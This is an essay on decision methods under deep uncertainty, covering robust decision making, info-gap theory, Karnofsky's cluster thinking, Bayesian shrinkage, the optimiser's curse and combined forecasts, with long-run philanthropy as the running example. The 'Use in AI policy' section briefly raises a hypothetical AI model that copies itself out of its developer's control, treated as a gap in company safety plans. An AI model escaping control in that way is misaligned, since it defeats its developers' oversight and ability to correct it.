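The tax alone did best when businesses were much alike, learned little from one another and gained little from wider use of the technology. Once these effects were more than negligible, the combined policy usually did better. Differences between businesses helped the combined policy because some businesses were then already close to adopting the new technology. A subsidy could lead these businesses to adopt it, and their experience then made adoption cheaper and less risky for the rest. With moderate values for the other parameters, the combined policy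 did better when risk aversion was low or high, and the tax alone did better at levels in between. Subsidies without a tax were never viable.

Robalino and Lempert brought in probabilities only at the end, when they calculated how confident someone would have to be that these spillover effects were important for the combined policy to be the better choice. A probability of about one third was enough. A minister who cannot say whether the true figure is 50 or 80 per cent can still act on this result, but one who thinks it may be anywhere from 10 to 80 per cent needs some further rule. Mogensen and Thorstad think that all three policies would probably be permissible under the Liberal rule, for example, but since subsidies alone never came out ahead, the rule would presumably allow only the other two.

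Finally, the researchers searched about 5,000 points across the full range of parameters for cases that contradicted their conclusion. The tax alone also did better when there was no learning, when there was little learning and businesses had identical preferences, and when energy costs had no effect on economic growth. The last exception depends on a parameter outside the chosen five, so narrowing the analysis to those five had hidden it. At some other points, chance variation between runs was too large to tell which policy was better.

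The larger weakness is that all 1,611 futures came from the same model. Robalino and Lempert say that its account of how businesses learn from one another is almost certainly a poor picture of real networks. They also mention an earlier version that was less favourable to the combined policy, in which climate damage depended on each year's emissions instead of the carbon dioxide that had built up in the atmosphere. Varying the parameters would never have revealed this effect, because it came from a change in the equations.

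### Choices that can change the ranking

An analyst who follows the procedure still has to choose a measure of robustness, a way of searching for plans and a set of futures. Each of these choices can affect which plan ranks highest.

How much the choice of robustness measure matters varies a lot between problems. McPhail and colleagues compared maximin with maximax, which looks only at an option's best score. The two agreed on 95 per cent of comparisons for flood damage on a Dutch river, but on only 49 per cent for Adelaide's water supply, about what two unrelated rankings would produce. Earlier comparisons they review are also mixed. In one, maximising expected utility, taking precautions and minimising regret gave similar results. In another, two regret measures tended to agree, but the choice of measure could still significantly change which plan was selected. *How robust is a robust policy?*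 recommends separating a policy's average performance from its variation.

The way candidate plans are generated also affects the outcome of the analysis. Bartholomew and Kwakkel (2020), in *On considering robustness in the search phase of Robust Decision Making*, compared three methods of generating plans for a hypothetical town that releases pollution into a lake. The lake can recycle some pollution, but too much may change its condition permanently. The simplest method searches for plans that do well in a single reference future and only then tests them on many others. The second repeats the search in several futures where the first plans failed. The third and most demanding optimises robustness over a whole set of futures from the start. The more the search took robustness into account, the more robust the plans were, but the worse they did in individual reference futures. Letting the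 town adjust its policy over time made the plans more robust but did not reduce this loss of performance.

These choices also interact. *Solving the robustness puzzle* (Sangiorgio and Castelletti, 2025) found that, in two real water systems, the search method could matter a great deal when the scenarios covered a wide range of conditions, though the size of this effect depended on the robustness measure. A study that varies only one of these three choices may therefore give a misleading idea of how secure its ranking is.

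The choice of futures is the most troubling of the three for anyone interested in the long run. Ciullo, Domeneghetti and colleagues (2022), in *Belief-Informed Robust Decision Making (BIRDM)*, explain that the method assumes scenario neutrality, meaning that the way analysts generate futures does not affect how robust a decision looks, provided that the futures are evenly spread and cover a wide enough range. Several researchers have shown that this may be false. For example, suppose a plan fails whenever rainfall drops by more than 10 per cent. If the analyst samples evenly from a 20 per cent drop to a 20 per cent rise, the plan fails in 25 per cent of the futures. If the range starts at a 30 per cent drop instead, the plan fails in 40 per cent of them, even though the evidence about rainfall has not changed.

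### Info-gap theory and the best guess

Info-gap decision theory, the work of the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim, avoids having to set the limits of the range in advance, because it measures robustness outwards from a best guess. If *g* is the best guess, *t* the required result and *v*(*a*, *u*) the result of action *a* when the true conditions are *u*, then

robustness(*a*) = the largest distance *h* such that *v*(*a*, *u*) ≥ *t* for every *u* within *h* of *g*.

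The rule selects the action with the greatest robustness in this sense. It requires a way to measure distance from the guess, but no probabilities.

A familiar objection to info-gap theory is that its rule tests plans only near the best guess. For example, suppose the best guess for a region is that rainfall will fall by 5 per cent. Plan A works for any change between a 15 per cent fall and a 5 per cent rise, so it tolerates an error of 10 percentage points in either direction. Plan B works for anything from a 12 per cent fall to a 40 per cent rise. A ranks higher under info-gap theory because B tolerates an error of only 7 points on the dry side. But if rainfall could plausibly change by up to 40 per cent either way, B works over 65 per cent of that range and A over 25 per cent. If the best guess were a 10 per cent rise, the ranking would reverse, and A would fail even if the guess were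 right.

If the planners have good reason to trust their guess, A may well be the better choice, because the conditions in which only B works are far from that guess and perhaps unlikely. The objection is strongest under deep uncertainty, where advocates of info-gap theory most want to use the theory. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso's school-leaver can visit the colleges and form an estimate worth testing, but a donor cannot form such an estimate about the year 2500.

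Robust decision making reduces dependence on a best guess but doesn't eliminate it. Robalino and Lempert designed their tax and their subsidy to work best at the average value of every parameter, and kept most parameters at their averages during the main comparison. The simplest of Bartholomew and Kwakkel's variants searches for plans in a single reference future. In both cases, analysts shape the options under one set of assumptions before testing them more widely.

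### Does the method choose an action?

The RAND researchers have described their method in two ways. In 2006 Lempert and three co-authors wrote that it "does not determine the best strategy" but reduces a complicated problem to a few trade-offs for decision-makers to consider. In 2002 Lempert had called robustness and satisficing particularly appropriate criteria for deep uncertainty, which sounds much more like advice on how to choose.

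Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, treats the first description as central to the whole field. Philosophers usually start with a completed table of options and states of the world and argue about which rule to apply. The applied methods often have no recognisable rule, and they mainly help people decide what to put in the table. Helgeson's example is a simplified study of whether Boston needs to expand its reservoirs. The target is a 95 per cent chance of fully meeting demand in any year, and the analysts work out which combinations of temperature and rainfall would make the existing reservoirs miss it. This divides all possible climates into two groups, "too dry" and "wet enough", so climate scientists only have to estimate how likely each group is instead of forecasting the climate in detail.

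Helgeson points out that this simplification puts climates in which the reservoirs narrowly miss the target in the same "too dry" group as climates in which they fail badly. The dividing line is also specific to the existing reservoirs, so it may be less useful for judging a new one.

Mogensen and Thorstad accept that framing is a large part of the method, but think it cannot be the whole method, because the designers of a tool for presenting decisions must assume something about what makes a decision good in order to know which information to emphasise. They credit Lempert with the objection that focusing on robust satisficing is too narrow, since robust decision making is compatible with several choice rules. They reply that proponents of robust decision making do recommend robustness and satisficing, and that this recommendation deserves scrutiny even if people can use the tools without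 it.

The Boston example supports Mogensen and Thorstad on this point. With a target of 90 per cent instead of 95, the line between "too dry" and "wet enough" would move, and so would the set of futures that scenario discovery identifies as failures. People therefore judge what is good enough when they frame the problem, before anyone applies a decision rule. Still, the method leaves choices open. It did not determine whether the water agency should accept 25 failures, or show governments how likely the spillovers from new technology were.

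### Evidence that it improves decisions

Lempert and his co-authors said in 2006 that whether their method leads to better decisions would ultimately need to be tested empirically. Mogensen and Thorstad report that the evaluations so far look at how decision-makers use and perceive the tools, and do not follow long-run results. The main claim is therefore still largely untested, which is understandable because the method dates from the turn of the millennium and deals with policy over many decades.

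In RAND's own accounts, Lempert and colleagues report that the California water agency built agreement on its revised plan even among customers who doubted climate change, and that the terrorism insurance analysis contributed significantly to the debate before Congress renewed the guarantee. But agreement on a plan doesn't show that it will lead to a good outcome, and Congress might have renewed the guarantee without the analysis. Waiting for results would help only a little. The water agency's plan was designed for 200 futures, and the agency will have experienced only one by 2030, which is a poor test of the plan.

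Mogensen and Thorstad conclude that the appeal of robust satisficing for long-term policy has to rest mainly on intuitions about what a reasonable choice looks like. A supporter could also point to the poor record of conventional forecasting, or argue that the method fits what psychologists know about human error. Mogensen and Thorstad respond that the failures of forecasting don't favour robust satisficing over other alternatives, including ones that nobody has developed yet. They add that people have very little evidence about which decision procedures work well over long periods, and that the uncertainty would not be so deep if they had more.

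### What is missing for effects over centuries

The method needs a simulator, a bounded set of futures and an agreed measure of success. The water agency had all three. Its model connected rainfall and construction to costs, evidence about climate and water use limited which futures were worth simulating, and the managers could say what counted as failure. They could also find out every few years whether supply was falling behind demand.

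For the donor considering mosquito nets, the simulator is the weakest part. Demographers can model births and deaths for some decades, but nobody has a credible model linking an extra child today to the quality of life in 500 years. Robalino and Lempert could rule out any combination of parameters that failed to reproduce 1995, but nobody has a record of comparable effects over centuries for ruling out bad models of the far future. The problem is worse for questions on a cosmic scale, such as whether it would be good for civilisation to spread beyond Earth.

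Without that discipline, the limits on the set of futures are also arbitrary. In the rainfall example, moving one limit changes the share of failures from 25 to 40 per cent. When it is unclear whether an action's effect is good or bad, moving a limit could easily change the result from good in most futures to harmful in most.

Disagreement about the measure of success is easier to handle. Analysts who hold different moral standards could run the analysis once under each standard and see where the results differ. This might show that whether the action is good or bad on balance depends almost entirely on the choice of standard, which would be useful to know even though it would not settle which standard is right.

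Monitoring would also help the foundation much less than it helped the water agency, which got most of its gain from checking progress and changing course. If M5 differs from the foundation's other models only in what happens after 300 years, the staff have nothing to watch for and no chance to stop. They can still ask, without a computer, which assumptions would make their project harmful. That would give them a list of dangers, some of which they may be able to reduce, but it wouldn't show whether the project does more good than harm.

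### Use in AI policy

By 2026 people had recommended the method for AI policy more often than they had used it. RAND issued advice on AI investments that year, but much of the other work consists of proposals. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that AI companies' safety policies concentrate on preventing harm and give too little attention to what happens if prevention fails. The policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind resemble the water agency's revised plan in that they set capability levels at which stricter safeguards take effect. But these triggers are mostly internal to each company and treat each type of hazard separately. They do not cover, for example, a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but cannot improve itself.

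Mengesha proposes a public register of responses to such scenarios. An independent panel would choose the scenarios, and AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. A public authority would then look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. The register resembles the framing and revision steps of robust decision making, but people would write and compare the responses without first testing policies on thousands of simulated futures.

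A full analysis would need a simulator of how AI systems, companies and governments affect one another, and its builders would have little history to check it against. Mengesha notes that other high-risk fields learned to coordinate through decades of practice, whereas AI governance has to learn this before the events that usually prompt it. The method looks more promising for narrow questions with a clear definition of failure, such as whether hospitals could keep working through a large AI-assisted cyberattack. Analysts have neither the simulator nor the signs to monitor that they would need to judge whether a safety policy makes the next thousand years better or worse.

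## Cluster thinking and limits on what one argument can weigh

A donor who can't simulate the next thousand years can still use arguments, but these differ greatly in quality. One may rest on dozens of medical trials and another on a guess about how many people could live around other stars. In 2014 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, proposed a way to combine such arguments in the GiveWell blog post *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking*. His main idea is that a very uncertain argument should have only limited influence on a decision, however large the benefit it implies.

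### Sequence and cluster thinking

Sequence thinking means making a decision using a single model that combines a chain of best guesses. Karnofsky's example is Robin Hanson's case for cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them later. Hanson listed ten conditions, gave each a probability of 50 to 80 per cent, and concluded that signing up was worthwhile. Multiplying ten such probabilities gives an overall chance of between 0.1 and 11 per cent.

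Cluster thinking means weighing the conclusions of several models while limiting the influence of the uncertain ones. A cluster thinker might look at Hanson's calculation, the opinion of doctors and the history of similar promises, and consider which choice each supports. Both methods can use the same information, but they differ in how far a single large number can outweigh everything else. A sequence thinker can use expert opinion to discount an estimate, and a cluster thinker can include an expected-value calculation as one of the models.

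Karnofsky decides how much influence a model should have by its "robustness". He means something like the odds that a conclusion would stay the same if the person holding it had more information, more perspectives or more intelligence, not good performance across a range of conditions. Robustness is also different from precision. Someone may be unable to say exactly how likely a friend is to repay a loan, yet be sure that nothing they could learn would change their mind about lending the money. And a result calculated to three decimal places may have to be abandoned as soon as somebody notices a missing factor.

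Cluster thinking often goes with what Karnofsky calls regression to normality: the stranger the action an argument recommends, the more secure the argument has to be before he takes it seriously. One way to apply this is to treat "what seems normal is good" as one more model in the cluster. Karnofsky thinks effective altruists often regress to normality too little, and most other people do it far too much.

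### How a cap changes the choice

Karnofsky compares a charity that vaccinates children against rotavirus, a cause of severe diarrhoea, with one that funds basic research to make space colonisation more likely. A sequence thinker estimates the lives saved per dollar for each and then discounts both estimates. They halve the vaccination estimate because the evidence may be too favourable, then halve it again because of doubts about the organisation, which leaves a quarter of the original figure.

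The estimate for space research loses 95 per cent because the calculation is speculative, then 75 per cent for doubts about the organisation, 80 per cent because experts seem to prefer vaccination, and 95 per cent because charities like the first one have better track records. That leaves

0.05 × 0.25 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.000125.

Even after these seemingly severe penalties, space research comes out ahead if its raw estimate is more than 2,000 times larger. Since space could hold an enormous number of people, the raw estimate might easily be a million times larger. Space research would then come out 500 times better after the penalties.

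Suppose a donor awards points instead. The discounted calculation favours space research, but the donor caps it at two points because it is so uncertain. Expert opinion, track record and the quality of the organisation each add one point for vaccination, which wins by three points to two. It would win by the same margin even if the raw estimate for space research were a trillion times larger.

The points are invented, and Karnofsky gives no rule for setting them. They also count some considerations twice, because the calculation already includes discounts for the organisation, the experts and the track record. Karnofsky's own description of cluster thinking includes the same kind of double counting.

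A cap can also change the hypothetical foundation's choice among its projects. Without a cap, P has the highest average score, 16. If the foundation treats every score above 20 as 20 and every score below −20 as −20, P's average falls to −2 and Q has the highest, 7.4. Q has the highest average at any cap from 3 to 58.

A uniform cap is cruder than what Karnofsky has in mind, which is a limit that depends on how uncertain each model is. If M1 and M2 are the speculative models and the foundation caps only their scores, at 20, P's average falls to −8. If M5 is the speculative model instead and the foundation caps only its scores, at 10 in either direction, P's average rises to 24. Because caps limit negative scores as well as positive ones, they make a donor more cautious only when the speculative models are the optimistic ones.

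### The Bayesian version

A large enough estimate can outweigh any fixed discount. Karnofsky had already described an adjustment without this weakness in GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011). His simplest example is a choice between a restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars and one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second rating more. The review site BeerAdvocate adjusted for this by adding ten reviews to each beer's total at the site's average rating, which was 3.66 at the time. The same formula would give the two restaurants 3.97 and 4.70.

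For charities, the average takes the form of a prior, which describes what a person believes about the value of such actions before seeing the new estimate. Suppose the prior is a bell curve with mean *m* and standard deviation (a measure of spread) *σ*. If the new estimate is *E* and its error follows a bell curve with standard deviation *s*, then

adjusted value = (*m*/*σ*² + *E*/*s*²) / (1/*σ*² + 1/*s*²).

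With a prior centred on zero and a standard deviation of 1, this simplifies to *E*/(1 + *s*²). An estimate of 10 with an error of 1 shrinks to 5, while an estimate of 1,000 with an error of 100 shrinks to 1,000/10,001, or about 0.1. Each estimate is ten times its error, but after the adjustment the first is about 50 times as large as the second.

Karnofsky uses the formula to respond to Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger demands a few dollars and threatens to harm an unimaginable number of people if refused. Someone who thinks there is only a 0.01 per cent chance that the threat is real should apparently still pay if the number is large enough. If an estimate of *X* also has an error of *X*, its adjusted value is *X*/(*X*² + 1). Larger threats then count for less, with the adjusted value falling from about 0.1 when *X* is 10 to 0.001 when *X* is 1,000.

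This works because the error grows with the claim. If the error stays fixed, a larger estimate still has a larger adjusted value, so shrinkage alone does not impose a cap. Neyman's *How much do you believe your results* (2023) describes how a cap can arise when people don't know the size of the error. In its example, trials test many health treatments whose true quality has a standard deviation of 1. The noise is between 1 and 3 in most trials but greater in some, so a spectacular result is evidence that the trial was very noisy. The highest estimate of true quality is 0.57, from a result of about 2.8, and any higher result gives a lower estimate.

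How far to discount an extreme estimate depends heavily on how common extreme successes are. A reader's comment on *How much do you believe your results* points out that if the best treatment is ten standard deviations above the average, ordinary measurement error hardly matters. The philosopher Toby Ord similarly told Karnofsky that bell curves are the wrong distributions for cases such as Pascal's mugging. Karnofsky (2014), in *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, replies that the discount does not depend on bell curves, because an estimate compatible with almost anything will barely change any reasonably informative prior. In his worked example, which allows for extreme outcomes, one model has an expected value of about 156 billion, but combining it with two more modest models lowers that to 5,289.

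Karnofsky seems right about estimates this vague. But perhaps not every argument about the far future is so vague, and someone who has studied space colonisation for years may reasonably think that theirs is not.

### Shrinkage and the sign

Shrinking an estimate towards a prior centred on zero makes it smaller but never changes its sign, so shrinkage alone cannot settle whether an action does more good than harm. It does change how confident a person should be about the sign. After the estimate of 1,000 shrinks to 0.1, the remaining standard deviation is about 1, so the probability that the action does good is only about 54 per cent.

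Changing the centre of the prior can also change the sign. The same estimate of 1,000 becomes −0.1 with a prior centred on −0.2, and 0.3 with one centred on 0.2. For an estimate this uncertain, the sign depends mostly on the prior. A donor who is clueless about the long-run effects of mosquito nets doesn't know where to centre the prior. If the evidence allows any centre between −0.2 and 0.2, some members of the donor's probability set give a positive expected value and others give a negative one.

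The choice of prior can matter a great deal even when everyone agrees that a project does good. David Barry, commenting on the 2011 post, started from an estimate that a type of health programme saves a life for $100, and assumed this figure was among the best 5 per cent. Barry's prior is about $4,500 per life if the costs of most charities in the field differ by up to a factor of 10,000, and about $260 if they differ by up to a factor of ten.

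### Missing factors and the optimiser's curse

One of Karnofsky's arguments for cluster thinking is that a single mistake can ruin a long calculation. If one of Hanson's conditions deserved a probability of 1 in 100,000 instead of 50 per cent, the overall chance of success would be 50,000 times lower. Overlooking a necessary condition always makes a plan look more likely to succeed than it is, so this is a good reason to distrust plans with many steps. The argument is less helpful for judging whether a plan's overall effect would be good or bad, because a calculation may also omit side effects, and we can know that some are missing without knowing whether they are good or bad.

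A second reason for distrust applies even when each estimate is unbiased. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, show that people who choose the option with the highest estimate should expect disappointment, because they have probably overestimated its value. Suppose three options are equally good and each estimate has a standard error of 1. On average, the highest estimate is 0.85 too high. If the true values are instead one unit apart, people choose the best option 73 per cent of the time and the average disappointment is still 0.54, according to Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction. With 30 equally good options, the disappointment is about two standard errors, as Muehlhauser notes in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (2011).

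The curse can even make a harmful project look good. If three projects each have a true value of −0.5, the highest of the three estimates will average 0.35, and a foundation will usually fund one of the projects.

It also favours poorly studied options. In another of Neyman's examples, 1,000 trials have noise of 1 and another 1,000 have noise of 3. The best results come from the noisier trials, although the treatments in the two groups are equally good on average. Someone who knew the noise levels would count only 50 per cent of a result from the first group and 10 per cent of a result from the second.

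Smith and Winkler recommend Bayesian adjustment, which they call "disciplined skepticism". Donors can do this without cluster thinking, by shrinking the doubtful figures inside a single model. The charity evaluator GiveWell mostly takes this approach. One study it uses found that treating children for intestinal worms raises their adult income by 10 per cent, but GiveWell's *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* (2023) explains that GiveWell counts only 13 per cent of this effect, or a rise of 1.3 per cent.

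GiveWell says it cannot tell whether this cut is too large or too small. It had also missed some noise in its adjustments for insecticide resistance, which reduced the modelled effect of mosquito nets by 59 per cent in Chad but by only 14 per cent in neighbouring Nigeria. GiveWell still consults experts and considers track records separately, because adjusting the numbers in a model cannot correct for benefits or harms that the model leaves out. The optimiser's curse is therefore a strong argument for scepticism about high estimates, but a weaker one for cluster thinking.

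### The record of combined forecasts

Karnofsky also argues that cluster thinking resembles successful forecasting, which usually combines several models and doesn't let any one of them dominate. This is the easiest of his arguments to test, and most of the evidence supports it. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, reports that simple averages have often done better than more complicated weighting schemes. The usual explanation is that people have to estimate the best weights from limited data, and errors in those estimates can reduce accuracy by more than the best weights would improve it.

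Recent work suggests that combining forecasts also helps when the forecasters are AIs. In *AIA Forecaster* (2025), the mean, median and trimmed mean (which drops extreme values) of ten forecasts were all much more accurate than one forecast chosen at random, although most of the benefit came from the first few forecasts. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) cites an earlier result in which the combined forecasts of 12 AI models matched those of about 900 people.

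Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, asking whether two weaker AI forecasters could together match the strongest. They sorted 70 forecasters into 16 overlapping groups and compared those in each group on more than 1,000 questions. In 11 groups, at least one weaker pair did as well as the strongest forecaster or better, and in all 16 a pair came within 5 per cent of the strongest forecaster's error score. Adding more forecasters did not reliably help.

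Combining predictions does not always improve on the best single predictor. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, asked AI models and 346 managers to predict which of 30 crowdfunding projects would raise the most money. The best model put about 79 per cent of project pairs in the right order, and no combination of models or people did better.

Whether combining helps depends partly on how similar the forecasters' mistakes are. If *n* forecasts have errors of the same size and each pair of errors has correlation *r*, the average squared error of the combined forecast is

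*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*

times that of a single forecast. Ten forecasts with unrelated errors reduce it to 10 per cent. With a correlation of 0.5, ten forecasts reduce it only to 55 per cent, and no number of further forecasts can bring it below 50. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes that a weaker forecaster who makes different mistakes can add more than a stronger one who repeats the mistakes of the rest. Models of the far future often come from people who have read the same books and share the same assumptions, so their errors may well be similar.

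This evidence falls short of Karnofsky's conclusion in another way. Most of it concerns questions whose answers people soon learn. The AI studies also mainly combine probabilities, which can't go below 0 or above 1, so one absurd forecast can distort an average only so far. Estimates of value have no such limits. On the foundation's table, the mean selects P, but the median and the trimmed mean, which drops each project's best and worst scores, both select Q. All three methods improved the AI forecasts, so their success there doesn't show which one the foundation should use.

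### When the stakes really differ

Capping an argument's influence can mean ignoring a real difference in importance. Robert Wiblin, commenting on the 2014 post, imagines a donor who believes the solar system is all there is. A space colonisation charity gets the maximum score for possible impact but scores lower than another charity on everything else. Astronomers then discover that the universe is 10²² times larger. The charity's impact score can't go any higher, so the donor's decision stays the same. Wiblin suspects that cluster thinking improves the typical result but may lower the average one, because its failures are concentrated in the cases that matter most.

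Karnofsky thinks that an ideal reasoner could easily react as the donor does. This is plausible if the original estimate was so vague that it deserved almost no influence. But the astronomers' discovery is not vague, and it gives the donor no new reason to doubt that the charity can affect colonisation. A cap on the final estimate discards this reliable information along with the guesswork. However, if the donor doesn't know whether the charity makes a good future more or less likely, a larger universe increases the possible harm as much as the possible good.

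Nick Beckstead, a former GiveWell employee, raises a similar problem about warnings. He says that several minor considerations, such as rudeness or company policy, should not outweigh an uncertain argument that an action could cause a nuclear meltdown. Karnofsky answers that the limit on an argument's weight depends on how uncertain it is. Moderately certain arguments can matter a lot when the stakes are high, and only extremely uncertain ones must always remain minor. This resolves the meltdown example if the danger is reasonably plausible, but someone has to judge how plausible it is, and a small change in that judgement may change the decision.

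Karnofsky's own experience suggests that people can set the limits too low. He says he at first resisted several ideas he later considered extremely important, including the benefits of letting workers move between countries and some effective altruists' views about the most worrying global catastrophic risks. The arguments had looked naive to him, but their supporters had researched them more thoroughly than he realised. He does not reject long shots in general, and describes GiveWell as one.

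Carl Shulman suggests that many of the enormous differences between estimates come from uneven comparisons, such as counting effects on future generations for one cause but not for another. He expects that if people made the strongest case for each cause, the estimated effects of the leading options would not differ in size by ten orders of magnitude, though they might still differ in sign. Karnofsky replies that it is hard to say how much the estimates would converge. If Shulman is right, caps are less necessary for comparing the size of benefits, but the problem of cluelessness remains.

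### Whether one good model could do the same job

Ord also objected that Karnofsky's 2011 post criticised only bad calculations of expected value, not the practice of maximising it. A sequence thinker could include expert opinion, track records and the risk of missing factors in one model, with proper Bayesian adjustments, and would then not need a separate method.

Karnofsky partly agrees. He regards both styles as approximations to an ideal way of reasoning, and his *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* tries to describe that ideal in a single formula. It starts with two bets. One pays $100 if a fair coin lands heads, and the other pays $100 if a little-known company goes public, which the investor guesses has a probability of 50 per cent. Both have an expected value of $50. But if the investor has a poor record, Karnofsky thinks that this should count more heavily against the second bet,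 because the calculation behind it is less secure. If model *i* gives an expected value of *eᵢ* with uncertainty *uᵢ*, and the models' errors are unrelated, then

combined value = (*e*₁/*u*₁² + *e*₂/*u*₂² + …) / (1/*u*₁² + 1/*u*₂² + …).

Beckstead applied the formula to two models, one giving 1,000 with an uncertainty of 10 and the other giving 10,000 with an uncertainty of 100. The combined value is about 1,089, even though a value that low is almost impossible under the second model. If only one model can be right and each has a 50 per cent chance, the expected value is 5,500. Owen Cotton-Barratt adds that when two confident models disagree this much, it is sensible to conclude that one of them is badly wrong, not that the truth lies between them.

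Karnofsky accepts that Beckstead's method is right for rival models, but says that his own models are different ways of thinking about the same question, each of which provides some information. This seems fair for an investor's calculation and past record, but it fits the mosquito nets less well. The views that a larger population is good and that it is bad are rivals, so it would be a mistake to average them as if they were imperfect measurements of the same thing.

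The better defence of cluster thinking is practical. Someone who relies on a single model has to get many things right, including the size of their own adjustments. Karnofsky imagines someone who is drunk and has thought of a clever argument for jumping from a height. They could discount the argument because they are drunk, but their drunkenness could also distort the size of the discount. A firm limit on what any strange argument can justify is safer. People guessing about the next thousand years are arguably in a similar position, although the limit protects them only if normal behaviour is reasonably safe.

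Cluster thinking also makes it easier to rationalise. Beckstead worries that someone with ten arguments for a conclusion can lose one and point to the other nine. With a single explicit model, critics can at least see which assumption to attack. Karnofsky recognises this advantage and recommends using sequence thinking to explore and discuss ideas, and cluster thinking to make the final choice. Cotton-Barratt suggests going back to the assumptions whenever two models give very different answers, which may reveal a mistake in one of the models.

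None of this helps much if every available model is bad. Limiting the influence of the least reliable models makes the decision depend more on the others, which may be only somewhat more reliable than a wild guess. A vaccination charity's estimate of deaths prevented may be excellent for the next ten years but omit nearly everything that determines whether the charity's total effect is good. If the foundation's M3, M4 and M5 all omit the same long-run effect, capping M1 and M2 does not help the foundation account for that effect when choosing between Q and R.

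Karnofsky answers that the outside evidence in a cluster covers some of what the models omit. He finds that expert opinion often predicts which conclusion the arguments he hasn't thought of will support, and that following ordinary moral rules often has unexpected good results. Both observations come from cases where people could eventually see the results, so they are weaker evidence about effects that nobody will live to observe.

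## Simple arguments and past success as guides

Karnofsky is taking a shortcut when he trusts ordinary moral rules because they have often turned out well. Nobody has good models of the far future for testing an action, so people look for visible features of the action that might indicate how it would turn out. One is that there is a short argument for it, and another is that similar actions worked well for people in the past who knew much less than we do.

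### Short arguments

*Beware brittle arguments* (2013), by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, is about claims that something generally thought good, such as economic growth, does harm through a particular side effect. Christiano distrusts these claims because they usually depend on several uncertain propositions and fail if any one of them is false. He thinks the general case for economic progress or better information would hold even if our expectations about the future were badly wrong.

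The arithmetic supports this distrust. If an argument has five steps, and each has a probability of 80 per cent given the ones before it, the whole argument holds with a probability of

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.33.

If each step of an argument independently has a 0.8 probability of holding, a one-step argument holds with probability 0.8 and a five-step argument with probability of about 0.33. The effect predicted by the five-step argument would therefore have to be about 2.4 times as large to count equally in an expected-value calculation.

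But this is a reason to doubt any single complex effect, and an action has many of them. Suppose that every effect can lead to two others, each with a probability of 80 per cent. For each possible one-step effect, there are 16 possible five-step effects, of which 5.2 will occur on average. Long chains therefore matter more in total than short ones, unless effects shrink at each step or the good and bad ones cancel out.

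The complex effects would have to cancel quite precisely for the simple effect to determine whether the action is good on balance. An action might have one simple effect, worth 10 units with a probability of 80 per cent, and 50 complex effects, each worth 5 units of good or harm and dependent on five steps that each have a probability of 80 per cent. The simple effect adds 8 to the expected value, and each complex effect adds or subtracts about 1.6. The total is 1.4 if 23 of the complex effects are good and 27 are bad, but −1.8 if 22 are good and 28 are bad.

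Anthony DiGiovanni, whose argument for cluelessness was the subject of the Effective Altruism Forum's 2026 competition, makes this objection in general terms. DiGiovanni agrees that an effect with a simple argument behind it probably holds in more possible worlds. But concluding that simple effects determine the total requires either a reason to think that the complex ones nearly cancel or a low limit on the probability that any of them matter, and DiGiovanni finds neither.

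Ignoring effects beyond a certain number of steps doesn't help much, because the answer can depend on where one stops. In *Charity Cost-Effectiveness in an Uncertain World*, Tomasik (2013) imagines an argument about safer seat belts with his younger self, who changes his mind at every step. Seat belts prevent deaths, which is good, but the survivors each go on to eat over a thousand chickens, which seems bad on balance. Safer cars also encourage driving and therefore parking lots, and paving land prevents many wild animals from living short and painful lives. More driving also worsens climate change, which may make the world less stable.

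The length of an argument is also hard to measure. Growth makes people happier by making them richer, and it makes farm animals suffer by letting people buy more meat. These two arguments are equally short but support opposite conclusions. The general case for growth seems simpler than the objections partly because the argument ends at people being better off. Showing that growth improves the next thousand years takes more steps.

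The number of routes to a result matters as well as their length. The EA Forum's *Broad vs. narrow interventions* contrasts mosquito nets, which save lives by one short route, with promoting peace, which could reduce the risk of human extinction by many long ones. If peace has ten independent routes to some benefit, each with five steps that are each 80 per cent likely to succeed, the probability that at least one route works is 98 per cent. Having many routes is a better defence of broad improvements than the simplicity of the arguments for them. But if there were also ten such routes to some harm, that harm would be just as likely.

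Christiano also argues that good developments tend to encourage one another, so each probably does about as well as the average. That may be true, but we have only observed the average for past developments.

### What worked for people who knew less

Tomasik imagines an altruist in 1800 who wants to do as much good as possible. They would have known almost nothing of modern economics, biology or computing, and would almost certainly have guessed wrong about which specific issue would matter most centuries later. But they might have guessed correctly that peace, wisdom, philosophical reflection and institutions that help people cooperate were worth promoting. Tomasik thinks promoting these may have been close to the best thing anyone could do in 1800, which suggests it may still be among the best options.

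Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, gives a similar example set in 1500. Someone reads about a telephone in a novel and wants people in the future to communicate over long distances as well as possible. Sketching telephones would be pointless. Becoming a teacher, or resisting political and religious threats to science, would help whoever eventually worked out how to build one. Beckstead adds that this case for helping indirectly holds only if later generations want the same thing and are far better at achieving it, and if there is no very effective way to work on it directly now.

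The first condition is easy to meet for telephones but harder for altruism. Tomasik says the biggest danger of leaving problems to later generations is that those generations may be intelligent but not share our values. His main concern is reducing suffering, and he recognises that a wiser civilisation might spread life, and suffering with it, through space. He still expects more wisdom to be good on balance, even for people with unusual values, because wiser people should be more willing to compromise.

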